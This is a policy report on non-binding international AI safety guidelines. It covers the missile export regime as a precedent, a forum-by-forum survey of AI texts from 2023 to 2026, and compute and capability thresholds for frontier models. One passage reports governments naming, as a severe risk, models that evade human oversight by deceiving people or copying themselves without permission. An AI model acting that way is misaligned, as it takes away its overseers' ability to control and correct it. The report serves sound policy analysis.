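# Non-binding global AI safety guidelines for frontier model deployment: what they could cover and who has tried them

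## What a non-binding AI guideline is and how it can have effect

A non-binding global AI safety guideline is a text in which governments, companies or both agree how the most capable AI models should be released and used, without taking on a legal duty to follow it. In *Forging Global Cooperation on AI Risks*, a report for the Paris Peace Forum, Rice and Lindsey Curtet (2025) found that global governance of AI had relied largely on non-binding principles and codes of conduct with no common foundation. Whether a shared guideline would change what developers do depends mostly on what happens after governments endorse it. A non-binding arrangement on missile exports provides nearly forty years of evidence on this point.

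### Basic terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable available. "General-purpose" means that one model can write software, answer questions about biology and draft letters, so its developer cannot foresee every use. Deployment means putting a model to use, whether for the public, for selected customers or inside the developer's own company, which can happen well before anyone outside can buy access.

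With most commercial models, customers send requests to computers that the developer controls, so the developer can watch for abuse or close an account. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters (the numbers that determine how the model responds) and run the model on their own machines, and the developer cannot recall those copies.

Misuse is the deliberate use of a model to do harm, as opposed to harm caused by a malfunction. Rice and Lindsey Curtet prefer the phrase "adversarial use", which avoids the difficulty of establishing intent. Examples of misuse include cyberattacks, help with biological or chemical weapons, manipulation of public opinion, and fake content aimed at individuals. Safeguards are measures that reduce misuse, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, monitoring what users ask of it, and checking who may use it. Several of these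 stop working once the weights are public, because anyone who downloads the model can train the refusals out of it and nobody is monitoring how it is used.

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which a developer must add safeguards or hold back release. A developer might set one at the point where a model could seriously help a person with ordinary scientific training make a known biological weapon.

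### Four instruments that are easy to confuse

A treaty creates duties under international law, and governments usually have to ratify it at home before those duties apply. The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, opened for signature in September 2024, was the first binding treaty on the subject. Five months later, Rice and Lindsey Curtet described its endorsement as limited, although the United Kingdom and the United States had signed it.

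A political declaration by states, such as the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, records shared aims or commitments but creates no legal duty. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body that works on codifying international law, is now drafting guidance on texts of this type. Fife (2026), in *Non-legally binding international agreements*, reported that the Commission's drafting committee had provisionally defined them as written agreements between states or international organisations that "as such" create no rights, obligations or other binding effects under international law. The committee chose "as such" with care, because these agreements can still have legal relevance and can have binding effects in a participant's domestic law.

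A technical guideline issued by government agencies is narrower and more detailed. In 2023, the British and American cybersecurity agencies published one on secure AI development for the people who build and run the systems. Its influence comes more from the agencies' expertise than from any promise by a head of government. The Commission's draft definition also covers agreements between ministries, agencies and cities, so it could include a guideline that agencies of several states adopt together.

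A company pledge is a developer's promise to the public or a government. The drafting committee left private entities out of its definition. A broken pledge may still have legal consequences, for instance under laws against misleading customers.

Real texts mix these types. The G7 governments wrote the 2023 Hiroshima code of conduct but addressed it to the organisations that develop advanced AI. With any such document, it helps to ask who is promising what to whom.

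### How a text without legal force changes conduct

The simplest effect of a guideline is to create a common expectation. A developer that delays a risky release loses business if a rival goes ahead, and a government that restrains its own companies faces the same problem if other governments don't restrain theirs. With a guideline, each party knows what the others have said they will do. That makes restraint less risky, but only if the parties can find out what the others are actually doing.

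A guideline's text can also become part of national law. Officials who want to regulate a new technology need definitions, lists and thresholds, and it is easier to borrow these than to write their own. Once a legislature has copied a guideline into law, following it is a domestic legal duty, with penalties for breaking it. A government can also take the lighter step of refusing to buy from suppliers that do not follow the guideline.

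Courts and insurers can also give a guideline effect. In a negligence case, a court asks what a reasonably careful developer would have done, and a guideline that most developers have endorsed is an obvious place to look. An insurer can make compliance a condition of cover. Similarly, members of Fife's committee pointed out that a non-binding agreement between states can count as evidence of how they understand an existing treaty. *International Soft Law* (Guzman and Meyer, 2010) makes the related argument that international tribunals' rulings, though non-binding beyond the dispute at hand, affect every state subject to the rule they interpret, including states that never consented to the interpretation. For AI developers, this route is still mostly untested.

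A government or company that ignores a standard it has publicly endorsed also suffers some damage to its reputation, though probably less than it would for breaking a treaty. The damage depends on other parties being willing to complain. Hathaway's *Nonbinding International Agreements* gives reputational damage and reciprocal penalties as reasons why negotiators may prefer a binding text.

### The Missile Technology Control Regime

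The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) provides examples of most of these effects both working and failing. The G7 countries set it up in 1987, after secret negotiations that began in 1983, to slow the spread of missiles able to carry nuclear weapons. They later widened it to cover the delivery of chemical and biological weapons. It has 35 members and no permanent secretariat. The MTCR describes itself as "an informal political understanding among states" and has no provisions for verifying compliance.

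The members' promises are quite specific. They apply a common export policy, the Guidelines, to a common list of goods and technology, the Annex. Category I of the list covers complete rockets and drones that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres, along with their major parts. The MTCR Guidelines set "a strong presumption to deny" exports of these items, and governments do not authorise any export of factories for making them. Category II covers less sensitive equipment, much of it with civilian uses, which members license case by case. Members also undertake to consult one another before selling something that another member has refused to sell. This "no-undercut" rule addresses the fear that restraint only hands the sale to a rival. But the Guidelines leave every export decision to the "sole and sovereign judgement" of the exporting government.

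The 500-kilogram and 300-kilometre figures work like a capability threshold would in an AI guideline, using a measurable property as a proxy for a danger that is harder to measure.

The arrangement became enforceable through domestic law. In November 1990 the United States Congress turned the informal list into a trigger for sanctions on foreign companies. Under the U.S. Code's *Transfers of missile equipment or technology by foreign persons*, if the president determines that a foreign company has knowingly supplied listed items to a missile programme in a country outside the regime, penalties follow according to the category:

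| What the company supplied | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Category II item | Two years without US government contracts or export licences for missile equipment and technology |
| Category I item | At least two years without any US government contracts, or licences for anything on the US list of controlled arms |
| Either, where it substantially helped a country outside the regime to build missiles | In addition, a ban of at least two years on importing the company's products into the United States |

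The president can waive the penalties on national security grounds. The law also exempts exports authorised by a government that adheres to the MTCR's standards, which gives governments outside the MTCR a reason to adopt them. The definitions in the U.S. Code include the Annex and "any amendments thereto", so a change that diplomats agree informally becomes part of a binding American statute.

Other countries took up the list through UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, which obliges all states to maintain effective export controls. *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Crossroads* (Brockmann, Bromley and Héau, 2022) explains that many states that received help in building those controls adopted the European Union's list or another one that incorporates the MTCR Annex. The non-binding regime thus supplied much of the technical content for meeting a binding duty.

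The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime* credits the regime with hindering ballistic missile programmes in eight countries, including Argentina, Brazil, Iraq and South Africa, but says it has been less effective against cruise missiles and drones. It is hard to tell how much the regime itself contributed, because American pressure outside it also played a part and nobody can know what would have happened without the regime.

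China's record shows both the reach and the limits of the Guidelines. Kan's *Chinese Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1996) records that the United States determined twice, in 1991 and 1993, that China had broken the Guidelines by sending missile components to Pakistan. China was not a member then and is not one now, but it agreed to follow the Guidelines after American sanctions and pressure. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China* (2024), official American sources indicate that the Chinese state has stopped transferring complete missile systems, but that Chinese companies and individuals have continued to supply missile programmes in countries such as Iran and Pakistan. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the Research Service repeated this finding in May 2026. China's agreement changed the state's own conduct much more than that of Chinese firms, which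 is a worrying precedent for an AI guideline because companies build and release nearly all the models it would cover.

Members have also not always told one another promptly when they refuse an export, as they are supposed to. The no-undercut rule cannot work without these reports. The Arms Control Association cites a 2002 study by the US Government Accountability Office that found 65 percent of members were not reporting refusals on time, and adds that slow or missing reports continued afterwards.

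The regime's most telling failure involves the United States, which led its creation. Large military drones fell under Category I, and American manufacturers complained that they were losing sales to China, which was not bound by the same restraint. The United States tried to have the Guidelines changed, but Russia opposed this and every decision needs consensus. In July 2020 the United States announced that it would treat a subset of drones flying slower than 800 kilometres an hour as Category II. *Missile Technology Control Regime Reform* (Wilson and Swope, 2025) describes a further loosening of American policy in January 2025, under the Biden administration. The State Department went further in September 2025, when it began to review drone exports as it reviews fighter aircraft, according to *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025). Reuters (2025) noted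 that this change made it possible to sell more than 100 Reaper drones to Saudi Arabia.

The threshold was precise and never changed, but its precision did not help because each government decides for itself what the threshold applies to. Reputational pressure did little either, and Brockmann and colleagues describe the international response to the 2020 decision as muted. Some American analysts want to go further. *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, treats the targeted spread of American missiles and drones as part of the solution and calls for radical reform of the presumption of denial.

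### Whether to start with a non-binding text

Supporters of non-binding agreements argue first that they attract more states and can be adopted faster. According to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Questions about HCoC*, the Hague Code of Conduct, a 2002 text on ballistic missiles, has no legal force because its drafters wanted wider political support and saw it as a first step towards regulation. It gained that support, and in 2020, 176 states voted for a UN resolution backing it. Non-binding texts also avoid ratification, which helps explain why governments like them. Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2023) found in *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* that such agreements increasingly overshadow both treaties and other binding agreements in American practice.

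Talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, suggest how slow it can be to seek binding rules instead. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes more than a decade of discussion in which states have agreed on some core principles but not on whether new rules are needed. In September 2025, a group of 42 states said they were ready to negotiate a new instrument, without specifying whether it should be binding. Others replied that existing law was enough.

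A non-binding guideline is quick to revise only if its drafters also choose a quick way of making decisions, such as a majority vote on technical annexes. The MTCR's members could legally update their list every month, yet slow updating is among the most frequent complaints about the regime. Brockmann and colleagues attribute this less to a shortage of meetings than to the difficulty of getting every member to agree on how dangerous a new technology is, and on where to draw a line when no technical standard exists. An AI guideline would face both problems.

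In May 2025, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, called for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons. Hathaway prefers binding agreements because they give the parties a commitment they can enforce directly and may allow domestic courts to play a role. Non-binding texts tend to be vaguer, and parties can follow only the parts that suit them. Rice and Lindsey Curtet make this criticism of international cyber policy, where long negotiations often ended in voluntary norms with no means of enforcement. Skipping ratification can also reduce scrutiny. Bradley and colleagues point out that the US executive branch did not systematically report non-binding agreements to Congress or disclose them to the public, and that recent legislation has closed only part of the gap.

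The criticism that non-binding rules delay binding ones is harder to judge. The Hague Code was meant as a first step, yet twenty years after its adoption, Brockmann and colleagues still found no treaty establishing a norm against the spread of missiles. This is consistent with the criticism, but equally consistent with the possibility that states would never have agreed to a missile treaty, in which case the Code and the MTCR did not delay one.

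## What governments have agreed so far, forum by forum

Since October 2023, governments have issued non-binding texts on AI through the G7, a series of AI summits, the United Nations, the G20 and the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). Anyone drafting a guideline would want to start from wording that states have already accepted, but there is less of it than you might expect from the number of documents. The detailed passages on misuse all date from 2023 and 2024. China endorsed only one of the three texts that contain them, and none of the texts sets a capability level at which a developer should hold a model back.

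### The AI summits

The British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. They singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern and recognised a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, and each government would make its own policies. They also said developers of the most powerful systems should test them for safety and be open about how they plan to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities, but did not say which test results should stop a release.

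Ministers from 27 countries and the EU went further at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, by describing two kinds of severe risk. One was a model that could meaningfully help non-state actors make or use chemical or biological weapons. The other was a model that could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers did not include cyberattacks among these risks, although they had featured at Bletchley. China took part in the summit but did not endorse the ministers' statement.

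The wording on weapons is the closest a large group of governments has come to a test of uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with a model than with other available tools. But the ministers did not say which tools to compare a model with. A model might help meaningfully compared with a textbook but add nothing compared with last year's models.

Ministers at the Seoul summit agreed to work with companies and researchers on thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. Sixteen companies made parallel pledges.

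About 60 signatories, including China, India and the EU, endorsed the statement from the Paris summit in February 2025. It was mostly about access to AI, jobs, energy use and competition, and it contained no thresholds. In the passage on safety, the signatories praised the earlier summits, noted the companies' pledges and promised further work on transparency and the integrity of information.

The United States and the United Kingdom both refused to sign the Paris statement, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice-President JD Vance warned in Paris against paralysing the technology with regulation (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). The British government complained that the statement gave too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. More text on security might have satisfied the UK without necessarily satisfying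 the US.

In February 2026 the Indian government hosted the fourth summit, where more than 80 countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and China, endorsed the New Delhi declaration. The signatories called for secure, trustworthy and robust AI, and welcomed a shared collection of testing tools and good practice. They left safety measures largely to voluntary action by industry and did not mention cyber or biological misuse. The United States could sign without changing its position on international rules because signatories were asked to do almost nothing. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the same summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI.

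### The G7 code for developers

The G7 governments issued the Hiroshima code two days before the Bletchley summit opened. It lists eleven actions for organisations that develop advanced AI. Under the code, developers should look for risks before release and throughout a model's use, using outside testers as well as their own.

The G7 listed the risks that testers should look for. They should consider how a model could lower the barriers to making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, including for non-state actors. They should also consider whether it could help people find software vulnerabilities, exploit them or carry out a cyber operation, bearing in mind that defenders can use the same abilities. The list also covers the control of critical infrastructure and models that copy themselves or train other models. The G7 also asked developers to protect model weights from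 theft, share information about incidents and publish the uses for which a model is and is not suitable.

The code also contains the nearest thing to a release limit in any of these texts, a provision that organisations should not develop or deploy advanced systems in ways that facilitate terrorism, enable criminal misuse or pose substantial risks to safety and security. But the G7 did not define "substantial", and each developer judges its own compliance. Two companies could release equally capable models, one with strong safeguards and one with hardly any, and both could claim to have followed the code.

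This level of detail was probably possible because a handful of close allies drafted the text and addressed it to companies, so the governments took on few duties themselves. Japan later gathered a "friends group" of about fifty countries in support of the Hiroshima process. This suggests that a larger group of countries will back a detailed text written by a smaller one, although most of these countries give up little by backing it because they have no frontier developers. An OECD scheme now collects reports from companies on how they apply the code.

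### The United Nations and China's plan

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created two AI bodies through a resolution that every member accepted without a vote. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members and writes a yearly report meant to inform policy without prescribing it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting of governments and others, and the resolution scheduled its first two sessions for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Both bodies deal only with non-military AI. The resolution sets out how they should work but contains no rules on releasing or using models.

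Agreement on the panel weakened when the UN General Assembly voted on its members in February 2026. The Assembly approved the 40 proposed members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. American diplomats argued that the panel went beyond the UN's proper role.

An earlier UN resolution has more on high-risk use. The General Assembly adopted the US-led text by consensus in March 2024, with China among its co-sponsors. In it, states called on one another to refrain from using AI systems that cannot be operated in compliance with human rights law. The resolution does not list such systems, so each government can decide that its own are acceptable. Bruun and colleagues found that many international discussions of AI and security in 2025 were still exploratory, with states agreeing on terms and identifying concerns more than devising ways to address them.

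China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai in July 2025. The plan proposes sorting AI risks into categories and tiers, testing systems for them, sharing information about threats and preparing for emergencies. It also calls for ways to trace AI services to prevent misuse. Much of the rest concerns open-source technology and help for developing countries. No other government signed the plan, but it is useful evidence of what China might accept. Like the Hiroshima code, it covers testing and sharing information about risks, even though no state helped draft both. It contains nothing as specific as the G7's description of cyber and weapons risks.

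At the same time, the Chinese government proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely seat. President Xi Jinping raised the idea again at the 2025 APEC summit in South Korea. According to Taiwan News, the leaders there adopted a declaration on AI that did not mention regulation. That document, a five-year AI initiative, opens with AI's potential to raise innovation, productivity and competitiveness (APEC, 2025).

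### The G20 and APEC texts of 2026

G20 technology ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September 2026 and produced a six-part statement. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026) lists the parts as innovation policy, public benefits, workforce skills, intellectual property, standards and supply chains; none is devoted to safety. The ministers used the words "secure" and "trustworthy" throughout but did not define them, and they said nothing about cyberattacks, biological weapons or holding back a dangerous model. They affirmed that "consumers will determine which AI models best meet their needs" through competition. That is reasonable for product quality, but buyers have little reason to care whether a model would help a stranger build a weapon.

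The ministers also adopted *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (G20, 2026), which cover technologies from research to adoption. Under the principles, governments should apply existing sector rules where appropriate and reserve new regulation for "novel considerations that existing legal frameworks cannot adequately address". When judging a rule, they should also weigh what people lose if adoption is delayed or never happens. Members should develop their own policies and preserve national sovereignty in governing new technology, "while allowing for engagement in international discussions".

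Jiji Press' *G20 Ministers Call for Curbing AI Development Regulations* presented the outcome as a call to refrain from rules that would hinder innovation. This fairly reflects the tone, but the principles leave more room for new rules than the headline implies. IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026) reports that Kratsios himself cited large-scale drone delivery as a technology that had needed new rules because existing aviation law did not suit it. A supporter of a frontier guideline could similarly argue that a widely available model able to assist with a pathogen is a novel consideration, since medicines law and laboratory rules cover products and premises but little general-purpose software. An opponent could answer that, under the same principles, each country should work this out for itself.

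It is slightly unclear exactly who agreed. The statement was made on behalf of the G20 ministers "who assembled in Chapel Hill" but does not name them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that all 20 countries had agreed, according to IANS. MLex reported that China accepted only part of a separate statement by G20 finance ministers, because of its language on trade imbalances and debt. MLex mentioned no such reservation about the technology statement.

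APEC has 21 member economies, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. China chaired it in 2026 and kept AI on the agenda all year. At a forum in Chengdu in July, APEC (2026) issued a statement that encourages AI development that puts security first and policies that address risks as well as adoption. The English text uses the word "secure", while the Chinese uses *anquan*, which covers both safety and security, so two governments can endorse the sentence with different dangers in mind. The statement also encourages members to support open-source models that have strong safeguards in development and deployment. The United States and China have rarely agreed on anything so close to a condition for open release. However, the statement does not define a strong safeguard, which is the main difficulty once a model's weights are public.

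APEC's digital ministers adopted a second statement that summer. CADE's *APEC adopts regional AI agenda focused on connectivity, skills, and trusted AI* describes the statement's main concerns as responsible use in industry and public services, internet access, skills and online safety.

APEC leaders met in Shenzhen in November. Two days before they adopted their main text, Chen Xu, the Chinese official who chaired the preparatory meetings, said that members were focused on safe deployment and had reached an important consensus on AI (AsiaOne, *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says*, 2026). He gave no details of what they had agreed, according to *APEC members reached consensus on safe AI use, China’s Chen Xu says* (Stan, 2026).

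APEC leaders adopted the Shenzhen Outlook on 19 November, and Xinhua published it the same day (*Full text*, 2026). In *Shenzhen APEC*, Singh (2026) thought it creditable that all 21 economies took part and adopted the Outlook and three other documents, on trade, innovation and connectivity, but judged the meeting a success for its host and not a breakthrough. APEC's summary accompanying the Chinese text, *2026年亚太经合组织领导人深圳展望* (2026), covers topics from supply chains and digital trade to energy, food, forests and corruption. It mentions technological innovation but not AI safety.

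### Does detail shrink as the list of signatories grows?

The table runs from the fewest endorsers to the most. For APEC it uses the Chengdu statement, which deals with AI specifically.

| Text | Endorsed by | US and China | Release limits | Cyber misuse | Biological misuse | High-risk use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's Action Plan (2025) | One government | China only | None; proposes testing | General wording on misuse | General wording on misuse | Risk tiers, no list |
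| Hiroshima code (2023) | G7 and EU | US only | No deployment posing "substantial risks"; no threshold | Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | Lower barriers to making weapons | Developers publish unsuitable uses |
| G20, Chapel Hill (2026) | 20 countries, by the US account | Both | None | None | None | Left mainly to existing sector rules |
| APEC, Chengdu (2026) | 21 economies | Both | Encourages open-source models with strong safeguards | None | None | None |
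| Seoul ministerial statement (2024) | 27 countries and EU | US only | Promise to work on thresholds | Not among the severe risks described | Meaningful help to non-state actors | Context of use counts in judging risk |
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | 28 countries and EU | Both | None; calls for safety testing | Area of special concern | Biotechnology an area of special concern | No restricted uses |
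| Paris statement (2025) | About 60 | China only | None | None | None | No restricted uses |
| New Delhi declaration (2026) | More than 80 | Both | None | None | None | No restricted uses |
| UN resolution on the panel and dialogue (2025) | All UN members | Both | None | None | None | None; military AI excluded |

Taken alone, the summit texts are consistent with the idea that larger groups agree on less. The 28 endorsers at Seoul described a specific kind of help with weapons that AI could give, the 29 at Bletchley identified areas of concern, and the much larger groups at Paris and New Delhi did neither. A larger group has more states that can object to any given sentence, and more whose main concern is something else, such as access to computing power.

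But the number of signatories cannot be the whole explanation, because the 20 countries at Chapel Hill produced a text with less on misuse than the 29 parties at Bletchley had three years earlier. The date of a text fits the pattern better. Every text with a specific passage on cyber or biological misuse predates January 2025, when the Trump administration took office and American policy turned against international AI rules. There are so few texts, however, and the summits grew as American policy changed, so nobody can separate the two effects with any confidence.

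The most detailed wording on cyber and biological misuse that both the United States and China have endorsed is still the Bletchley Declaration's mention of cybersecurity and biotechnology. A drafter can therefore say that both governments accept these as the right subjects, but the two have not agreed on what a model must be able to do before it becomes a problem.

All this favours splitting the work between a small group with technical knowledge, which could write the definitions and thresholds, and a larger one, which could endorse the general aim. The missile regime described earlier grew in roughly this way, with seven governments writing the list that many others later copied. The danger is that states outside the small group may see the details as a rich countries' project. China is the most important case, and its absence from both the Hiroshima and Seoul texts shows that the danger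 is real.

### The International AI Safety Report

Governments have found it easier to cooperate on describing the evidence. The International AI Safety Report reviews research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how people might manage them. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report, which grew out of the Bletchley summit. An interim version appeared before the Seoul summit, the first full report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, with two shorter updates in between.

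More than 100 independent experts guided the second International AI Safety Report, and over 30 countries and international organisations, including the EU, OECD and UN, nominated experts, according to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*. The report sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society, but proposes no specific policies.

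This last feature explains much of the report's appeal, because a government that nominates an expert does not promise to restrain its companies and can draw its own conclusions from the findings. When experts disagree about how much a model helps a would-be attacker, the report can set out both views and the evidence for each, whereas treaty negotiators have to agree on where to set a limit. The writers control the contents, so governments do not have to negotiate each sentence. Governments do approve the summaries for policymakers line by line at the climate panel that people often compare with the report, which is slower but makes the conclusions harder for those governments to disown.

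A shared assessment is easier to support than shared rules, but it no longer has the support of every leading AI power. The United States declined to back the second report, as Bengio confirmed to *Time*, and in the same month it voted against the membership of the UN panel.

The report's findings are useful mainly for checking what a guideline can promise. According to CADE, the report warns that tests before deployment do not always predict how a model behaves in use, and that developers often keep key information to themselves. A guideline that relied entirely on a pre-release test reported by the developer would be weak for both reasons. The report can also supply common definitions to governments that do not want to borrow them from a rival's law. Its main limitation is that it is published yearly, so it will often describe models that newer ones have already overtaken.

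The UN panel now does a similar job with a broader mandate. Most of the world's governments have approved its members, which is not true of the older report's writers, but the older report focuses more narrowly on general-purpose models and has a longer record. A guideline could refer to both without treating either as the authority on whether a model is safe, which might be easier for the US government to accept.

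### Where a guideline could be agreed next

The next opportunity is the G20 leaders' summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026. Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026) lists support for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's official term for AI, among the summit's themes. The summit looks unlikely to produce a safety guideline. In July, *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) quoted delegates who said that the American hosts wanted to narrow the agenda to subjects such as immigration, crime, terrorism and investment. On 4 December, a Russian ambassador said that members still disagreed over several sections of the draft declaration (RIA Novosti, *При обсуждении декларации G20 есть разногласия, отметили в МИД*, 2026).

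Stan, drawing on Reuters reporting, writes that a White House official said before Chapel Hill that the United States would press G20 members not to establish new AI oversight bodies. Canada signalled that it would argue for balancing innovation with public trust and safety. The agreed texts contain the passage on national sovereignty but no promise to avoid creating new bodies, so the United States got only part of what it wanted.

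If Washington's objection is only to new institutions, a guideline could survive by relying on existing bodies. The chair of the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system, had just told G20 finance ministers that AI-driven cyber risk was the most immediate threat to financial stability (Stan). But President Trump went further in Shenzhen, vowing to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate or stifle AI (Castillo and Kurtenbach, *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics*, 2026). A voluntary text on release limits might count as such an effort even with no office or staff behind it. At the same gathering, Xi urged Washington to work with Beijing on AI's security risks and on keeping AI under human control (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

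Prime Minister Andy Burnham told reporters in September that Britain would try to broker a global AI agreement when it holds the G20 presidency in 2027, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026), which draws on Politico's reporting. Burnham argued that Britain could be an "honest broker" because of its relations with the EU, the United States and China, and the expertise of its AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. He also intended to assure Trump that Britain would take a measured approach.

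The presidency lets Britain set the agenda, convene experts and write the first drafts, but the G20 works by consensus, so Britain cannot outvote other members. Burnham's negotiators would also start from the Chapel Hill wording, and the United States could reasonably say that the members had already settled the matter in favour of national policy. The negotiators' best reply may be that the same ministers also allowed for international discussions and for rules on novel problems. Britain's record helps a little, because it refused to sign the Paris statement partly on the grounds that the text said too little about security, and it can present a narrow text on cyber and biological misuse as consistent with that position.

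Other forums have different drawbacks. The G7 has written the most detailed code, but China is not a member and the United States takes the chair in 2027. APEC includes both China and the United States but leaves out the EU, the United Kingdom and India. A UN text would have the widest legitimacy, but the United States voted against the panel's members, which suggests it would resist giving the UN a larger role. Switzerland is due to host the next AI summit in 2027. The summits have no fixed membership, so the hosts could invite the governments and companies that matter most for frontier models, and a state that disagreed could stay out without stopping the rest. The main risk at a summit is that a major power declines to sign, as happened at Seoul and Paris, whereas the main risk at the G20 is that one member's objection leads the others to remove most of the text's substance.

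The British and Swiss efforts could therefore be more useful if combined. Technical agencies from willing countries could draft the detailed sections for the Swiss summit, and G20 leaders could then welcome them in a sentence or two. China would need to be involved in the drafting from the start, since it is less likely to endorse thresholds that others have already set.

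## Which models a guideline covers and what limits it sets on release

Technical agencies drafting a guideline would need to settle its scope first, since release limits that make sense for a few frontier models would be unreasonable for a spam filter. Governments have so far used training compute, capability test results, and developer size to decide which models to cover.

### Training compute

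Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. For language models, a common rule of thumb is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. To process a token, the model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Calculating how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations per parameter, which gives the 6.

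Suppose a company trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. At 6 operations per parameter per token, training takes 1.2 × 10^25 operations. This is just over the EU's threshold for its strictest duties, which apply to general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", currently those trained with more than 10^25 operations, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025), a law on frontier AI, applies above 10^26 operations, so the company would need about eight times as much compute to reach that threshold.

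Compute is attractive mainly because a developer can do this calculation before training starts. California's Department of Technology has to review the law's definitions every year, and legislators told it to prefer tests that developers can apply early, that are simple and that outsiders can verify. Compute is simple and available early, but it is less easy to verify, because outsiders can only estimate the figure unless the developer publishes the sizes of the model and its training data.

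The bigger problem is that compute is often a poor proxy for what a model can do. The rule of thumb can also overestimate compute, because many models use only some of their parameters for each token. If the invented model used a tenth of its parameters for each token, its training would take 1.2 × 10^24 operations and it would fall below both thresholds.

Reinforcement learning makes training compute harder to calculate. During this stage, the model attempts many tasks and the developer adjusts it to make successful attempts more likely. Generating the attempts takes about two operations per parameter per token, and learning from them takes about six. If the invented model generated and learned from 55 trillion tokens of attempts, this would add 8.8 × 10^25 operations and bring the total to exactly 10^26. If the company counted only the learning, the total would be 7.8 × 10^25, well under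 California's line. The Californian definition covers "reinforcement learning" and most naturally includes both parts, though not explicitly. A guideline should make clear that both count.

Training compute also leaves out the computation used when a model runs. A company, or someone attacking a computer network, can get better results from the same model by letting it reason for longer or by running many copies on one problem.

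Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Training a 20-billion-parameter model on 5 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^23 operations, about a seventeenth of the EU's threshold. If a much larger model wrote many of those tokens, the small model may gain some of the larger one's abilities, but the operations used to train the larger model would not ordinarily count towards the small model's total.

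### Capability tests and developer size

A guideline can test what a model can do instead of relying on a proxy. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order signed on 2 June, directs agencies to build a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Because the test covers only cyber abilities, a model that was dangerous in biology but ordinary at hacking would not qualify.

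Keeping the test secret prevents developers from training a model to pass it and adversaries from learning what the agencies are most worried about. But the NSA both sets the threshold and applies it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that, as a result, nobody with the relevant expertise can catch mistakes, and proposes that federally funded research centres act as independent assessors.

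Officials finished the wider review framework in August 2026 but did not publish it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). It was still unpublished on 13 October, and outsiders could not tell which models it covered (Conner, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, 2026). Large companies had seen it, but open-source developers were largely left out (Stan, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, 2026). Other governments cannot adopt a threshold they cannot read, whereas the missile regime's list spread to other countries' laws partly because anyone could copy it.

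A more basic difficulty with using capability tests to decide which models a guideline covers is that nobody has the results until the model exists, so a developer needs some other reason to run the tests.

The size of the developer is the easiest measure to check. California puts most of its duties on "large frontier developers", meaning those that train a model above the compute threshold and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A smaller company with an equally capable model has to publish basic facts about the model, such as its intended uses, but not a safety framework or summaries of its risk assessments. This spares start-ups a lot of paperwork but makes less sense as a safety measure, because a model's usefulness to an attacker does not depend on its maker's revenue. The legislators acknowledged in the law that smaller companies'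 models might pose catastrophic risks in future and require further legislation.

It is probably best to use each measure for a different purpose. A regularly updated compute threshold can identify which developers should run capability tests, with an added provision for distilled models and others that perform unusually well for their compute. The test results can then determine which release limits apply. A company's size can reasonably affect how much it has to document, but not whether it tests for dangerous capabilities.

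### Testing before release

The simplest release limit is a promise to test a model first, so that the developer can find a dangerous ability before anyone outside the company can use the model.

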